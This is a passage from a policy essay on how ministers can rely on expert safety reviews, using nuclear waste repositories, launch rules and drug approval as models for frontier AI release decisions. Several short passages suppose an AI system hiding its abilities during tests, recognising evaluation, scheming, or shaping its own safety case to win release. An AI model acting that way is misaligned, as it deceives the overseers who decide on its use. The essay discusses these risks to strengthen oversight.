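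The four-page statement says only that such a movement would not have severe environmental consequences. That is fair, because 2 millisieverts is close to what people receive from nature in a year. But its readers would not learn that the plan could exceed the limit in a bad case. The omission was probably harmless in a decision about a research tunnel, and members of Parliament received the full appraisal as an annex. It would have mattered more at the licensing stage.

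STUK also argued that a delay would be expensive and that Finland might lose the experts it needed to finish the project. Both points may be true, but weighing them is the politicians' job. A regulator that argues for going ahead with a project makes it harder for a minister to treat its safety advice as neutral.

In *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (Finnish Government, 2000), ministers approved the project with conditions that need no engineering to understand:

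- Posiva could build space for about 4,000 tonnes of fuel, enough for the existing reactors under their existing licences. It had first asked for up to 9,000 tonnes, including fuel from reactors that nobody had approved, and had then narrowed its request.
- The decision would lapse if Posiva did not apply for a construction licence within 15 years.
- Before it got that licence, Posiva had to show how it could reopen the repository, how safe that would be and what it would cost.
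- The state would owe Posiva no compensation if it later refused the licence.

Without the last condition, each year of Posiva's spending would have made a later refusal more expensive for the government. The municipal council had voted 20 to 7 in favour, and Parliament ratified the decision by 159 votes to 3 in May 2001, according to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*.

Posiva applied for its operating licence at the end of 2021. The ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, if possible, and then extended the deadline three times. STUK explained the delays in a December 2025 notice titled *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* ("Disposal of spent nuclear fuel can begin once it is known to be safe"). Posiva had changed parts of the design during the review, including the type of clay, and had to show again that the clay would work.

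STUK gave a favourable opinion on 4 August 2026. Ministers could not have granted the licence without it, but they could still have refused (STUK, *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle*, 2026). According to TEM (2026), the Finnish economic affairs ministry, STUK proposed several conditions, including an earlier safety review than usual and an updated long-term safety case. The government granted the licence in October, the first for any used fuel repository (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). STUK must still carry out its own check before the first canister goes underground.

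### Sweden: two reviewers who disagreed

Swedish ministers had to choose between two official opinions. SKB, a waste company owned by the nuclear industry, had applied in 2011 to bury spent fuel at Forsmark by the same method. In January 2018 the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority advised the government to approve. On the same day the Land and Environment Court, whose members include technically trained judges, said SKB had not yet shown that the copper canisters would last. It listed five doubts about how copper might corrode or become brittle underground, and said the government should approve only if SKB settled them with evidence.

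The regulator and the court were partly answering different questions. The regulator expected to review the project again before construction and before operation, so it could leave some questions for later. The court was applying environmental law and asked whether SKB had already proved its case. A minister who saw only that one reviewer was for the project and the other against it could have thought they disagreed only about chemistry.

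SKB supplied more evidence on copper, and the regulator did not change its advice. The regulator also examined new results from LOT, an experiment in which SKB had buried heated copper in clay for years. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Final repository for radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel* describes these results as consistent with those from earlier phases and with the conventional understanding of how copper corrodes. The municipality of Östhammar, which could have vetoed the repository, approved it in October 2020.

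The Swedish government approved a repository for spent nuclear fuel on 27 January 2022. Its *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (2022) adopts the regulator's view that the method is safe "even over a very long time perspective". MKG's *The Swedish Government disregards the opinion of the Environmental Court* (2022), from an environmental group that reviews nuclear waste plans, calls the decision irresponsible because the industry had not shown that the canisters would work as intended. World Nuclear News' *Swedish government gives go-ahead for used fuel repository* describes both the regulator's and the court's opinions as positive, so an official who briefed a minister from that article would have reported no disagreement.

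Ministers could not settle the corrosion question themselves, but they could ask what would happen if the court turned out to be right, and when anyone would find out. Clay and rock would still hold back much of the radioactive material if some canisters failed early, and no fuel would go underground for at least ten years. The approval let the regulator check updated safety analyses at each later stage. According to SKB, the court and the regulator also had to set detailed conditions before construction could start. The disagreement therefore delayed the project and added conditions, which seems reasonable because further research might resolve the doubt.

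### Yucca Mountain: a grade without a pass mark

The US Department of Energy wrote the technical case for burying the country's used nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and it also recommended the site to the president. Congress had set up the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent body of scientists, in 1987 to check the department's work and report directly to Congress.

In January 2002 the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board told Congress and the energy secretary that the technical basis for the Energy Department's estimates was "weak to moderate at this time". Its *Response to Questions from Senators Harry Reid and John Ensign* (2002), written for Nevada's two senators, repeats that verdict. The board considered the work on volcanoes and earthquakes strong. It thought the work on the metal waste packages was weak because the department had little data on how they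 would corrode and the industry had used the materials for only a short time. It expected its view to improve if the department followed its recommendations and met no surprises.

The grade rates confidence in the department's estimates, not how likely the repository was to leak. But it was short, came from people with no stake in the project, and reached the legislators before they voted. These are large advantages over most of what ministers receive about AI.

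The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board didn't tell senators whether "weak to moderate" was good enough. A vote in favour would only allow the department to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a construction licence. Supporters could argue that moderate evidence was enough for permission to apply, and opponents could argue that the country should not commit itself to a site on weak evidence. In its *Summary Points* (2002), the board declined to judge whether anyone should approve the site, leaving that to policymakers. The board was right that this was not its decision. But STUK had said that its evidence was sufficient for one step and insufficient for the next without deciding for the politicians. It could do so because Finnish law had defined what each step required.

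In testimony to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, opponents of the site quoted the board's grade without its qualifier, "at this time". They added that the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, had highlighted 293 unresolved technical issues. That number is hard for a legislator to interpret, because a missing calculation counts the same as an issue that could end the project.

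President Bush approved the site in February 2002, and Nevada's governor used his right to object. Congress overrode him without attaching conditions, by 306 to 117 in the House in May and 60 to 39 in the decisive Senate vote in July. The department applied for its licence in 2008. The Obama administration halted the project two years later, before any used fuel had gone there.

The board had also told Congress that no single technical factor ruled the site out. Yucca Mountain might therefore have passed Finland's legal test, so the quality of the evidence cannot fully explain why the Finnish project continued and the American one stalled. Good technical advice does not replace the agreement of the people who will live with the risk. Eurajoki could have stopped the Finnish repository but voted for it, whereas Nevada fought Yucca Mountain from the start.

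### Nuclear-powered spacecraft: who decides depends on the odds

Some spacecraft carry radioactive material for heat and electricity, and a few are designed to carry a reactor. If the rocket fails, that material could fall on people. From 1977 the US government had a special approval process for such launches. In August 2019 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-20, replaced it with a three-tier process.

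| Tier | What puts a government mission there | Who authorises the launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Limited radioactive material, up to 100,000 times a standard amount from international transport rules | Head of the agency flying the mission |
| II | More material than that, or a chance of at least 1 in a million that an accident gives someone 5 to 25 rem, or a reactor with low-enriched uranium | Head of the agency, after an independent review |
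| III | A chance of at least 1 in a million that an accident gives someone more than 25 rem, or a reactor with more highly enriched fuel | The president or a White House office acting for the president, after an independent review |

According to *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions* (2019), from the Washington think tank CSIS, a radiation dose of 5 to 25 rem is roughly what a person would get from 5 to 25 abdominal scans. Someone who doesn't know what a rem is can still understand that comparison.

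The agency that wants to fly the mission writes a safety analysis report. A standing board then reviews the reports for missions in the upper two tiers. Its members come from the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to *Trump Issues New Launch Guidelines for Nuclear Spacecraft*. Several of them have no stake in the mission flying. The president can delegate third-tier decisions to the National Security Council or the White House science office, SpaceNews reports. The secretary of transportation licenses commercial launches in all three tiers, according to the White House's *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (2019).

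The memorandum also sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance that an accident exposes anyone to more than 25 rem. A mission goes to the president once that chance reaches 1 in a million, a tenth of the limit.

The system's weak point, however, is that the team that wants to launch also calculates the probability that determines whether the mission goes to the president. An estimate of 1 in 2 million keeps the decision inside the team's own agency, and the Shuttle estimates showed that engineers and managers can differ by far more than a factor of two. The rules partly guard against this by also considering facts that are hard to dispute, such as the amount of material and the type of fuel. A mission with a lot of material gets an independent review even if its own engineers think an accident is almost impossible, and the reviewers can challenge the estimate.

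An AI law could combine triggers in the same way, so that a large enough training run led to a review even when the developer's own tests looked reassuring.

| | Finland, 2001 | Sweden, 2022 | Yucca Mountain, 2002 | US launches, rules of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the case | Posiva, owned by power companies | SKB, owned by the nuclear industry | Department of Energy | The agency or company flying the mission |
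| Who reviewed it | STUK, helped by outside experts | The nuclear regulator and a court | Independent board of scientists | Board drawn from seven agencies, for the upper two tiers |
| What politicians had before them | Four-page statement, full appraisal and a summary of other bodies' opinions | Two opposing opinions | The board's letter and the energy secretary's recommendation | Safety analysis and the board's review, in the third tier |
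| Which doubts reached them | Safety not yet proven to licensing standard, with four weak areas named | Whether copper canisters would last | Basis "weak to moderate", with little corrosion data | Any gaps the board found |
| What conditions they set | Tonnage cap, lapse after 15 years, reopening plan, further licences | Further approval at each stage | None, but a licence was still needed | Limits on accident odds, set in advance |

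### The FDA's benefit-risk table

Most regulators decide without politicians, but they still have to explain their decisions to people outside their field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for new medicines with a table that its reviewers fill in as part of their assessment. It publishes the review after approving a drug.

The table has four rows: the condition the drug treats, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefits, and its risks and the plan for managing them. Each row has a column for "Evidence and Uncertainties", followed by one for "Conclusions and Reasons". Under the table, the reviewers explain in a few paragraphs why the benefits do or do not outweigh the risks.

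The two columns separate what the trials found from what the FDA concluded from it. The dispute over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows why this is useful. One large trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline, and a second found no benefit. Both showed that the drug removed a protein called amyloid from the brain. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven said no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Hardly anyone disputed that the drug removed amyloid, but critics rejected the inference that this would help patients. A reader without medical training can find that inference if the conclusion has its own column.

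The row on existing treatments would be especially useful for AI, where its equivalent would cover what criminals can already do. The evidence reported against Fable 5 included no comparison with existing tools. Whoever filled in this row would have to make that comparison or write that nobody knows. The row on benefits would cover what a minister has to weigh against the risks, which Goemans and colleagues' safety case template leaves out.

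For an AI system, the entry in the left-hand column would often have to be "no data". The FDA's table is also meant for specialists, unlike the drug facts boxes that researchers tested on patients, and its right-hand column still depends on specialists' judgement. The table makes a disagreement easier to find, but a politician couldn't tell from it who is right.

### Britain's nuclear inspectors and their two numbers

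The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, publishes reports on its main decisions, apart from passages it removes for security or commercial reasons. A typical project assessment report opens with a short summary of what the operator asked for, what ONR's inspectors checked, what problems they found and what they recommend. The technical argument follows.

ONR's permissions can be narrow. By 2018, inspections had found cracks in the graphite core of a reactor at Hunterston in Scotland that threatened the channels the control rods slide through. In August 2020, ONR let the operator restart the reactor for about six months. Its inspectors had to judge only whether this core would stay safe for that long, not whether cracked cores were safe in general. The operator needed a new safety case to run the reactor any longer.

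ONR also sets numerical targets in pairs, one upper and one lower. For the risk that an accident kills any particular person outside the site, the upper target is 1 in 10,000 a year and the lower is 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 100 people or more, they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. ONR expects a new plant's risk to be below the upper target. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until any further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Below the lower target, inspectors usually stop asking for more, although the operator's legal duty to reduce risk remains.

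A single limit makes a politician choose between safe and unsafe at a line that nobody can measure precisely. Two numbers leave a band between them in which cost and benefit openly count. The illustrative limit that Buhl and colleagues used for AI, 1 in 10 million a year for an event with 1,000 deaths, equals ONR's lower number for 100 deaths. A government that adopted it as a pass mark would hold AI developers to a stricter standard than British reactors must meet. The government might want that, since many AI systems may be in use at once, but its ministers should know that they are choosing a stricter standard.

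The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experience with WASH-1400, its reactor risk study, is a reason not to rely too heavily on whether a plant meets a numerical risk target. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses such targets to guide its inspectors, who can reject a design that meets all of them if the engineering is poor.

### What would carry over to frontier AI

The Finnish statement is probably the easiest example to copy. An independent reviewer of an AI system could write four pages with conclusions as headings, and use one heading to state which decisions the evidence does not yet support. For example, the evidence might support sales to 500 vetted companies for three months, but not general release, and fall far short of supporting publication of the weights. A minister could act on that without understanding the tests. Senators could also have learned from such a statement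 which decisions the evidence supported, which they could not learn from "weak to moderate".

These conditions would also carry over fairly well to AI. Instead of tonnes of fuel, a government could cap the number of customers, or the tasks that a system may do without a person approving each step. It could let an approval lapse after six months unless the developer submits a new case, as ONR did at Hunterston. Just as Finland demanded a reopening plan, a government could demand a plan for switching the system off, with an estimate of what that would cost the hospitals and banks relying on it. A law could also state that approving a training run gives the developer no claim to compensation if the government later refuses release. That rule would be very useful when a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

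The technical foundations are harder to copy. Finland's government was able to set its radiation limit before it saw the application because scientists had spent decades studying what radiation does to people. No comparable unit exists for measuring how much an AI system helps with a cyberattack. A government could still set a limit on deaths or damage in advance, but nobody could measure how close a system comes to it. Every part of the launch rules also depends on engineers being able to calculate how much radiation reaches someone on the ground. They have long records of failed rockets, and they can burn, crush and drop a fuel container to see whether it leaks.

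The contrast is less sharp for repositories. When the Finnish Parliament approved one for used fuel, no country had ever operated such a repository, and nobody can test a canister for 100,000 years. Parliament relied on calculations and on experiments that lasted a tiny fraction of that time. So a lack of past cases need not prevent a sensible decision. But the LOT results could reassure the Swedish regulator because they matched what it already knew about corrosion. An AI evaluator has far less to compare a result with, even before allowing for the possibility that the model may recognise it is being tested.

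Repositories also change little while people study them. When Posiva changed one type of clay, STUK needed time to work out what that meant for the whole design. An AI developer may change a model's training, tools and safeguards within a few months, and each change can invalidate an earlier finding. The FDA has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It requires manufacturers to report changes in how they make an approved drug and to get prior approval for major ones. That works because chemists can usually tell whether the tablet is still the same, but there is no agreed way to tell whether an updated model is still the same system for safety purposes.

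Reviewing a safety case also takes time. STUK and its outside experts spent more than 250 person-years on Posiva's project from 2000 to 2026, equivalent to about ten people working full time. To do that much work in the 30 days the White House procedure allows, a government would need about 3,000 reviewers, and that many qualified people would be hard to find. STUK could advise on the decision in principle within a year because it had already reviewed summaries of the safety work in 1985, 1992 and 1996. An AI regulator could likewise examine a developer's test methods, monitoring and shutdown drills all year round, before any application arrives. It would then have to check only what had changed when a new system came. This would help less when a system could do something no earlier one could, which is when a minister most needs a thorough review.

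The reviewers in all these cases also had a standard to review against, even when they disagreed. The Swedish court and regulator differed over whether SKB had met the law's requirements, but both could point to those requirements. Two competent AI reviewers, by contrast, might disagree about whether a good score on practice break-ins counts as evidence at all. If a government gets such opposing opinions, it should publish both, as Sweden did, and ask each reviewer what result would change her mind.

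The municipalities of Eurajoki and Östhammar could refuse to host a repository, so their consent gave the final decision a legitimacy that technical advice could not. An AI system has no host community to ask for consent, since anyone connected to the internet may bear the risk. The closest equivalent is a joint laboratory whose member states could each vote on publishing model weights. That would protect the members' citizens, but people in other countries would be as exposed as Nevada was and, unlike Nevada, would have no governor to object for them.

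## How much must a decision-maker understand, and when is it reasonable to defer?

Finland's ministers approved a nuclear waste repository although they could not judge for themselves how its copper canisters would corrode. They relied on STUK, the nuclear safety regulator, which was reasonable because they knew what it had checked and what it still doubted. A minister who approves a frontier AI system will also have to rely on experts. She needs a way to tell which experts to trust, and to know which parts of the decision she can't delegate.

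### How a layperson can judge experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because she doesn't have the expert's reasons. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that she may still have good reasons to think that one expert knows more than another. He imagined a layperson who has to choose between two experts who disagree, without relying on her own opinion of the subject. A minister is in this position when a developer calls a system safe and a reviewer disagrees. Goldman suggested that she look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record.

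A decision-maker who can't check most of what the experts say can still watch how they argue. If the reviewer answers all of the developer's objections and the developer leaves some of the reviewer's unanswered, the reviewer probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are weak evidence of expertise, because a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much. They are even weaker evidence now that either side can ask an AI system to draft them.

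Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman. She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and access to the internet can judge which scientists to believe about global warming by checking their expertise and honesty, whether they respond to criticism, and whether trustworthy experts agree. As an example of failing to respond, she describes a man who denies evolution and says that no fossils show one species turning into another. A palaeontologist describes six fossils that link a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can still tell that he hasn't answered.

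Of Anderson's checks, the one that works best for frontier AI is whether an expert answers a question or evades it. Suppose a reviewer asks whether a system recognised that it was being tested, and the developer replies that it passed every test. A minister can tell that this doesn't answer the question. However, the check catches only evasions, so a developer who gives a relevant but false answer will still pass it.

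Agreement among experts is often weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a minister thinks a system has a 50% chance of being safe (the figures here are invented). If an expert who is right four times out of five tells her it is safe, her estimate should rise to 80%. If an equally good expert runs separate tests and agrees, it should rise to about 94%. But if the second expert only read the first one's report, and would have endorsed it whether or not it was right, her estimate should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that more endorsements of this kind add nothing. Another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

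In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. There may well be exceptions, such as when followers chose carefully whom to follow, since their choice is itself some evidence. But the basic warning applies strongly to frontier AI, because most outside experts can't run their own tests of an unreleased system. If ten commentators have all read the same system card, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the developer's own opinion.

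Credentials don't settle the matter either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. Anderson would place all three at the top of her ranking of expertise, which runs from laypeople to leaders who have won a field's major prizes. Winning a prize for building AI systems also doesn't show that someone can judge whether one is safe, because the methods for judging safety are so new. When experts have not reached a consensus, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement. A minister can't do that for long, because a system that she neither approves nor refuses is in effect on hold.

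Interests are easier to check. Goldman cites a finding that studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of cases when non-profit organisations paid for them, but in only 5% when drug companies did. This may be partly because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. Even so, a minister who hears only from a developer's staff should expect a similar bias towards favourable conclusions. Independent critics have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to win funding, and this could apply to people who study AI dangers as well as to people who sell AI. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests, such as an employee's warning about her employer's product, deserves extra weight.

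Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. A layperson can't work out when an eclipse will happen, but on the day she can see whether the astronomer was right. Nobody can have such a record for AI catastrophes, but experts also make smaller predictions that come true or fail within months. Before each release, a minister could ask the developer and the reviewer to write down how long the safeguards will resist attack and how well outsiders will get the system to perform. After a few releases she would know whose forecasts to trust. A good record on small questions doesn't guarantee good judgement about disasters, but a bad record would be a strong warning. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves can vouch for others, so a reviewer with a good record could help her choose the next one.

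*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople can reliably reach better judgements in this way when experts conflict. That doubt may be justified for someone reading the news at home, or for a juror, who can't investigate the witnesses. But a minister can obtain much of the evidence that Goldman's layperson finds only by luck. She can make the developer and the reviewer answer each other in front of her, require them to declare their interests, and pay for separate tests.

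### Advice and deference during the pandemic

A minister may have these powers and still use advice badly. In 2020 British ministers had standing scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), and they constantly saw a chief scientific adviser and a chief medical officer. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late". The inquiry accepted that lockdowns saved lives but concluded that they became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that the failure to act sooner could have led to more than 20,000 deaths, though ministers and officials were under "extreme pressure".

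The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thought highly of SAGE's advice but found that ministers limited its usefulness by not stating clear objectives. Scientists can estimate what each option would do, but they can't say which is best without knowing what the government is trying to achieve. Ministers also told the public that they were "following the science", as if the scientists had made the choice. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, told the inquiry that the phrase had become a millstone round the scientists' necks.

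Ministers sometimes struggled to understand the advice itself. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. Johnson had some of the best advisers in the country and saw them often. Meeting experts more often therefore doesn't guarantee that a decision-maker understands them, so someone has to check.

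Ministers also relied on "behavioural fatigue", the theory that the public would tire of restrictions and stop obeying them, which no expert was ready to defend. People in government used it in March 2020 to argue against early restrictions. Hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence, and the inquiry later found that the theory had no grounding in behavioural science. Any minister could have asked which expert held this view and what it was based on.

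Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson (2025) think the inquiry should have gone further. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, they complain that it blames mistaken scientific assumptions without asking why people accepted them uncritically or why the advisers didn't challenge them. Heneghan and Jefferson are hostile to the inquiry, but these are fair questions, because a decision-maker who defers needs to know that somebody has tried to prove the advice wrong.

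The Covid inquiry recommends that SAGE recruit experts openly and include people from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and that the transparency principles for scientific advice also apply to other technical advice, according to the main recommendations reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). In its response, the UK government listed the failure to turn scientific advice into policy "in a transparent, methodical way" among the failures of the period. Publishing advice on frontier AI would let outsiders see who the advisers work for and whether any disagreed. Open recruitment would help less, because many of the best-informed applicants would come from AI developers.

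An inquiry report written five years later has the benefit of hindsight, so it may make the right choice look more obvious than it was. The pandemic also differed from most AI releases because infections were doubling every few days, so waiting for better understanding was itself dangerous. Delaying an AI system usually means losing money and convenience, although the harm can be greater if the system would help hospitals or protect networks against an attack already under way.

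### Putting a decision-maker's understanding in writing

Barrett and colleagues, in their 2026 work on understanding, propose a way to check whether a decision-maker has understood enough. They want her to grasp four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence;
- the system in its setting, including its users and the controls around it;
- the decision, including what it is for and what follows if it is wrong;
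- why she is facing this decision instead of an alternative.

A safety argument that holds in one setting may not hold in another. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on RobotCorp, an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent based on a Google DeepMind model. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. But the argument covered only Google's own use of the model, under Google's oversight. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion of damage, whereas RobotCorp would not accept $10 million. A government that relies on another country's safety assessment could overlook similar differences.

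The experts who know the system write the Understanding Basis, which contains the safety case and explains why the understanding behind it is good enough for the particular decision. They must show that the argument is coherent, has survived attempts to refute it, and rests on evidence whose origin they can trace. They must also list what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that aren't literally true but are true enough to be useful. The "cybersecurity apprentice" in Goemans and colleagues' template is probably one. No real apprentice has exactly those skills, but the description gives testers a standard to measure against.

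Finally, the experts compare their argument with what other fields know and explain any surprises. In the RobotCorp trial, the team read British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations and noticed dangers that their case had missed, such as an AI agent influencing staff or helping a malicious outsider reach company data. The method also includes questions to catch an argument that looks too tidy, such as whether the writers have represented dissenting experts or played down their views. That question would have been useful in the case of behavioural fatigue.

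The decision-maker then writes her own document, the Personal Understanding Statement. Its main claim is that she understands enough to make this decision on the basis of the experts' document. She supports this claim by showing five abilities (reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise) for each of the four things she has to understand.

A decision-maker doesn't have to understand every part of a safety argument herself. Barrett and colleagues allow "warranted deference", in which she says that she can't reconstruct a part of the argument, but knows what role it plays and has good reasons to trust the people who produced it. She has to write those reasons down. A reviewer's independence, separate tests and record of accurate forecasts would be enough, but it would not be enough to write that the experts were satisfied.

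In her register of what she doesn't understand, the decision-maker rates her grasp of each item as none, its role only, partial or full. She can leave a gap alone if her decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise she has to close the gap, defer with a stated reason, or not decide. One team member who wrote register entries for RobotCorp's decision could not say where the company's risk limit of 1 in 10,000 came from or what delay would cost, and marked both as gaps the decision depended on. Many ministers would have to record the same gaps for their own decisions.

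### A minister's release decision

The specimen summary of the cyber case shows how this might work. In that invented case, the system solved 11 practice break-ins and the apprentices solved 18, and the reviewer put the chance that the claim was wrong at 5 to 15%. Suppose the minister has read the summary and an official spends an hour testing her. The middle column contains questions slightly adapted from Barrett and colleagues, and her answers are invented.

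| Ability | Test | What the minister says |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Which claims could go without changing your decision? | The last system's score. The claim depends on the comparison with apprentices |
| Explain | Tell someone with no technical background why you are deciding this way, and what you don't fully grasp | "It can't help criminals." The official corrects her, because the claim is only that it can't turn a beginner into an apprentice |
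| Predict | An expert changes one fact. Write down the consequence before you hear the answer | If outsiders get the system to solve 19, she writes that the claim fails. If a shutdown drill takes nine days, she writes that nothing changes, which is wrong |
| Challenge | In six months your decision proves unsafe. What did you misjudge? | The system may have held back during the tests |
| Revise | You find that the technical team did not understand a risk you accepted on their word. What do you do? | She would sell to vetted companies only |

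The test exposes two mistakes that would have gone unnoticed if the official had only nodded in a meeting. She can correct the mistake about criminals in a sentence. The mistake about the drill shows that she has not connected the seven-day limit with the harm it is meant to prevent, since a new kind of attack could spread for two extra days. She reviews that assumption before filling in her register.

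| Item | How far she grasps it | Does the decision turn on it? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a computer marks the practice break-ins | Its role only | No, only the score matters | Records it and moves on |
| How the reviewer arrived at 5 to 15% | Its role only | Yes | Defers, because the reviewer ran separate tests, gains nothing from the sale and forecast the last system's results well |
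| Whether the system held back | Partially | Yes | Cannot defer, because nobody can yet check this properly |
| What a six-week wait would cost hospitals | Not at all | Yes | Asks the health ministry before deciding |

The decision-maker can reasonably defer to the reviewer's estimate, but not on whether the system held back, because the experts don't claim to know that. Deferring helps only when the experts know something she doesn't, so she can deal with a gap they share only by changing the decision.

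She then considers the official's request for an alternative, and sees that selling only to vetted companies would make the shared gap matter less. If the system did hold back in the tests, beginners would not have it yet, and records of real use might show it doing much better. Barrett and colleagues allow a decision-maker to call her understanding sufficient, sufficient subject to reservations, or insufficient. Hers is insufficient for a general sale and sufficient subject to reservations for a limited one.

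The RobotCorp team also changed its decision. They could not make a sound case for general use of the coding agent in the company, so they limited it to product developers, added controls, and finally asked only whether the company should pay for further safety work. Barrett and colleagues say their main finding is that checking whether people understood enough led the team to change the system and the decision. If a developer lets a minister answer only "yes" or "no", she cannot use her doubts to prompt such changes.

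### Too little time, or a good performance

The most obvious objection is that ministers don't have time for this. Barrett and colleagues wrote 33 tests for the RobotCorp decision. One takes 90 minutes, and another includes 15 minutes of questioning. No minister would do them all for each AI system.

A decision-maker doesn't need to understand the whole safety argument. The register lets her ignore whatever her decision doesn't depend on, and under the proposal people would do only as much work as each stage requires. Officials could choose a few tests for an ordinary release and save the longer ones for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. Before any request arrives, she could learn the parts that stay the same from one system to the next, such as what a practice break-in measures. If she still doesn't have time to understand a large decision, she could make a smaller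 one. For example, an hour may be enough to approve a trial with 50 companies but far too little to approve publishing the weights.

An official could take the full set of tests on a minister's behalf, but that lengthens the chain of trust. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open what could justify such a chain. A minister's chain may be longer, running through a senior official and an AI unit to the reviewer and then the developer. She can shorten it by questioning the person who ran the tests, even for ten minutes. This helps because each person in between may have left out a doubt.

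Another objection is that a minister can appear to understand an argument when she doesn't. Politicians are good at learning lines, and officials could coach her to give the right answers. She might also fool herself. One member of the RobotCorp team warned that a neatly constructed argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

Some of the tests are hard to rehearse. In one, an expert hides errors in an analysis without saying how many. In another, the decision-maker has to write down what each possible change on a list would do, and the expert keeps the list secret until the test. When she explains the system to a colleague, she passes only if the colleague can then restate the dangers correctly. Barrett and colleagues also suggest making her defend the case without help from an AI system. That matters more as developers use AI to write safety documents, since an AI system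 could in principle shape the case for its own release so that reviewers accept it.

Other tests offer much less protection. The decision-maker marks some of her own answers, and the project group judges others by consensus. In a ministry, the examiner would often be an official whose career depends on the person taking the test. The independent reviewer might be a better examiner, but would then be judging a minister who is supposed to question the reviewer's work. Publishing the results would discourage cheating, but it would also give the opposition a list of what the minister had failed to understand, so she would have good reason to keep that list short. A possible compromise is to keep the test results private and publish the register after the decision, so that Parliament can see where she deferred and why.

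The evidence for all of this is very thin. Four people worked on the RobotCorp trial for 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. Each took only one of the four things a decision-maker has to understand, so the trial didn't show that one person could understand all four together. They had also helped to write the safety case, which a minister would not have done. Even so, writing the statements forced them to admit that they didn't understand parts of it.

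The company's new controls did not exist, so the team could not weigh the evidence for them or calculate how confident to be. They only sketched how the method might apply to the argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Nobody has yet taken the tests or compared decision-makers who use the method with others who don't, so ministers who pass might decide no better than those who fail.

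### A delegate with a vote

For a delegate on the council of a joint laboratory, the method would change the preparation for a vote more than the vote itself. The independent reviewer would write one Understanding Basis for all the member states, and each delegate would write her own statement. She would need the papers at least a couple of weeks ahead, an adviser who understands them, and the right to question the laboratory's engineers herself. Because governments often give delegates voting instructions, her register would have to reach her government early enough to change those instructions. Otherwise, she would be testing her understanding of a choice her government had already made.

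Goldman's warning about followers applies to a council whose seven delegates all rely on the same reviewer. If all seven vote yes, the council still has only one expert opinion. The Covid inquiry found a similar problem in the UK, where the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had relied too much on London to lead. Small states can't each afford a team of testers, but several could share one that reports separately from the laboratory's reviewer. The team would have to run some tests itself, because it would add little if it only read the reviewer's report.

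Her statement would also cover the laboratory's question. The council might ask her whether to publish a model's weights when member states could give researchers the same benefits by letting them use the model on the laboratory's computers. She should be able to say why publication is being considered and who proposed it. A safety argument written for the laboratory's own use of the model would not show that the model is safe in her country's hospitals, just as Google's argument did not cover RobotCorp.

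A delegate who can't honestly claim to understand enough does not have to choose between approving and refusing. The gaps in her register can tell her which of the other options to propose:

- Delay, if someone could close the gap within weeks. She should name the test she is waiting for, so that the delay has an end.
- Narrow the approval, if the gap matters only for some users or uses.
- Attach a condition, if there would be a visible sign that an assumption had failed and the laboratory could still withdraw the system. The approval could lapse automatically when that sign appears.
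- Refuse, if nobody can close the gap and nobody could undo the harm.

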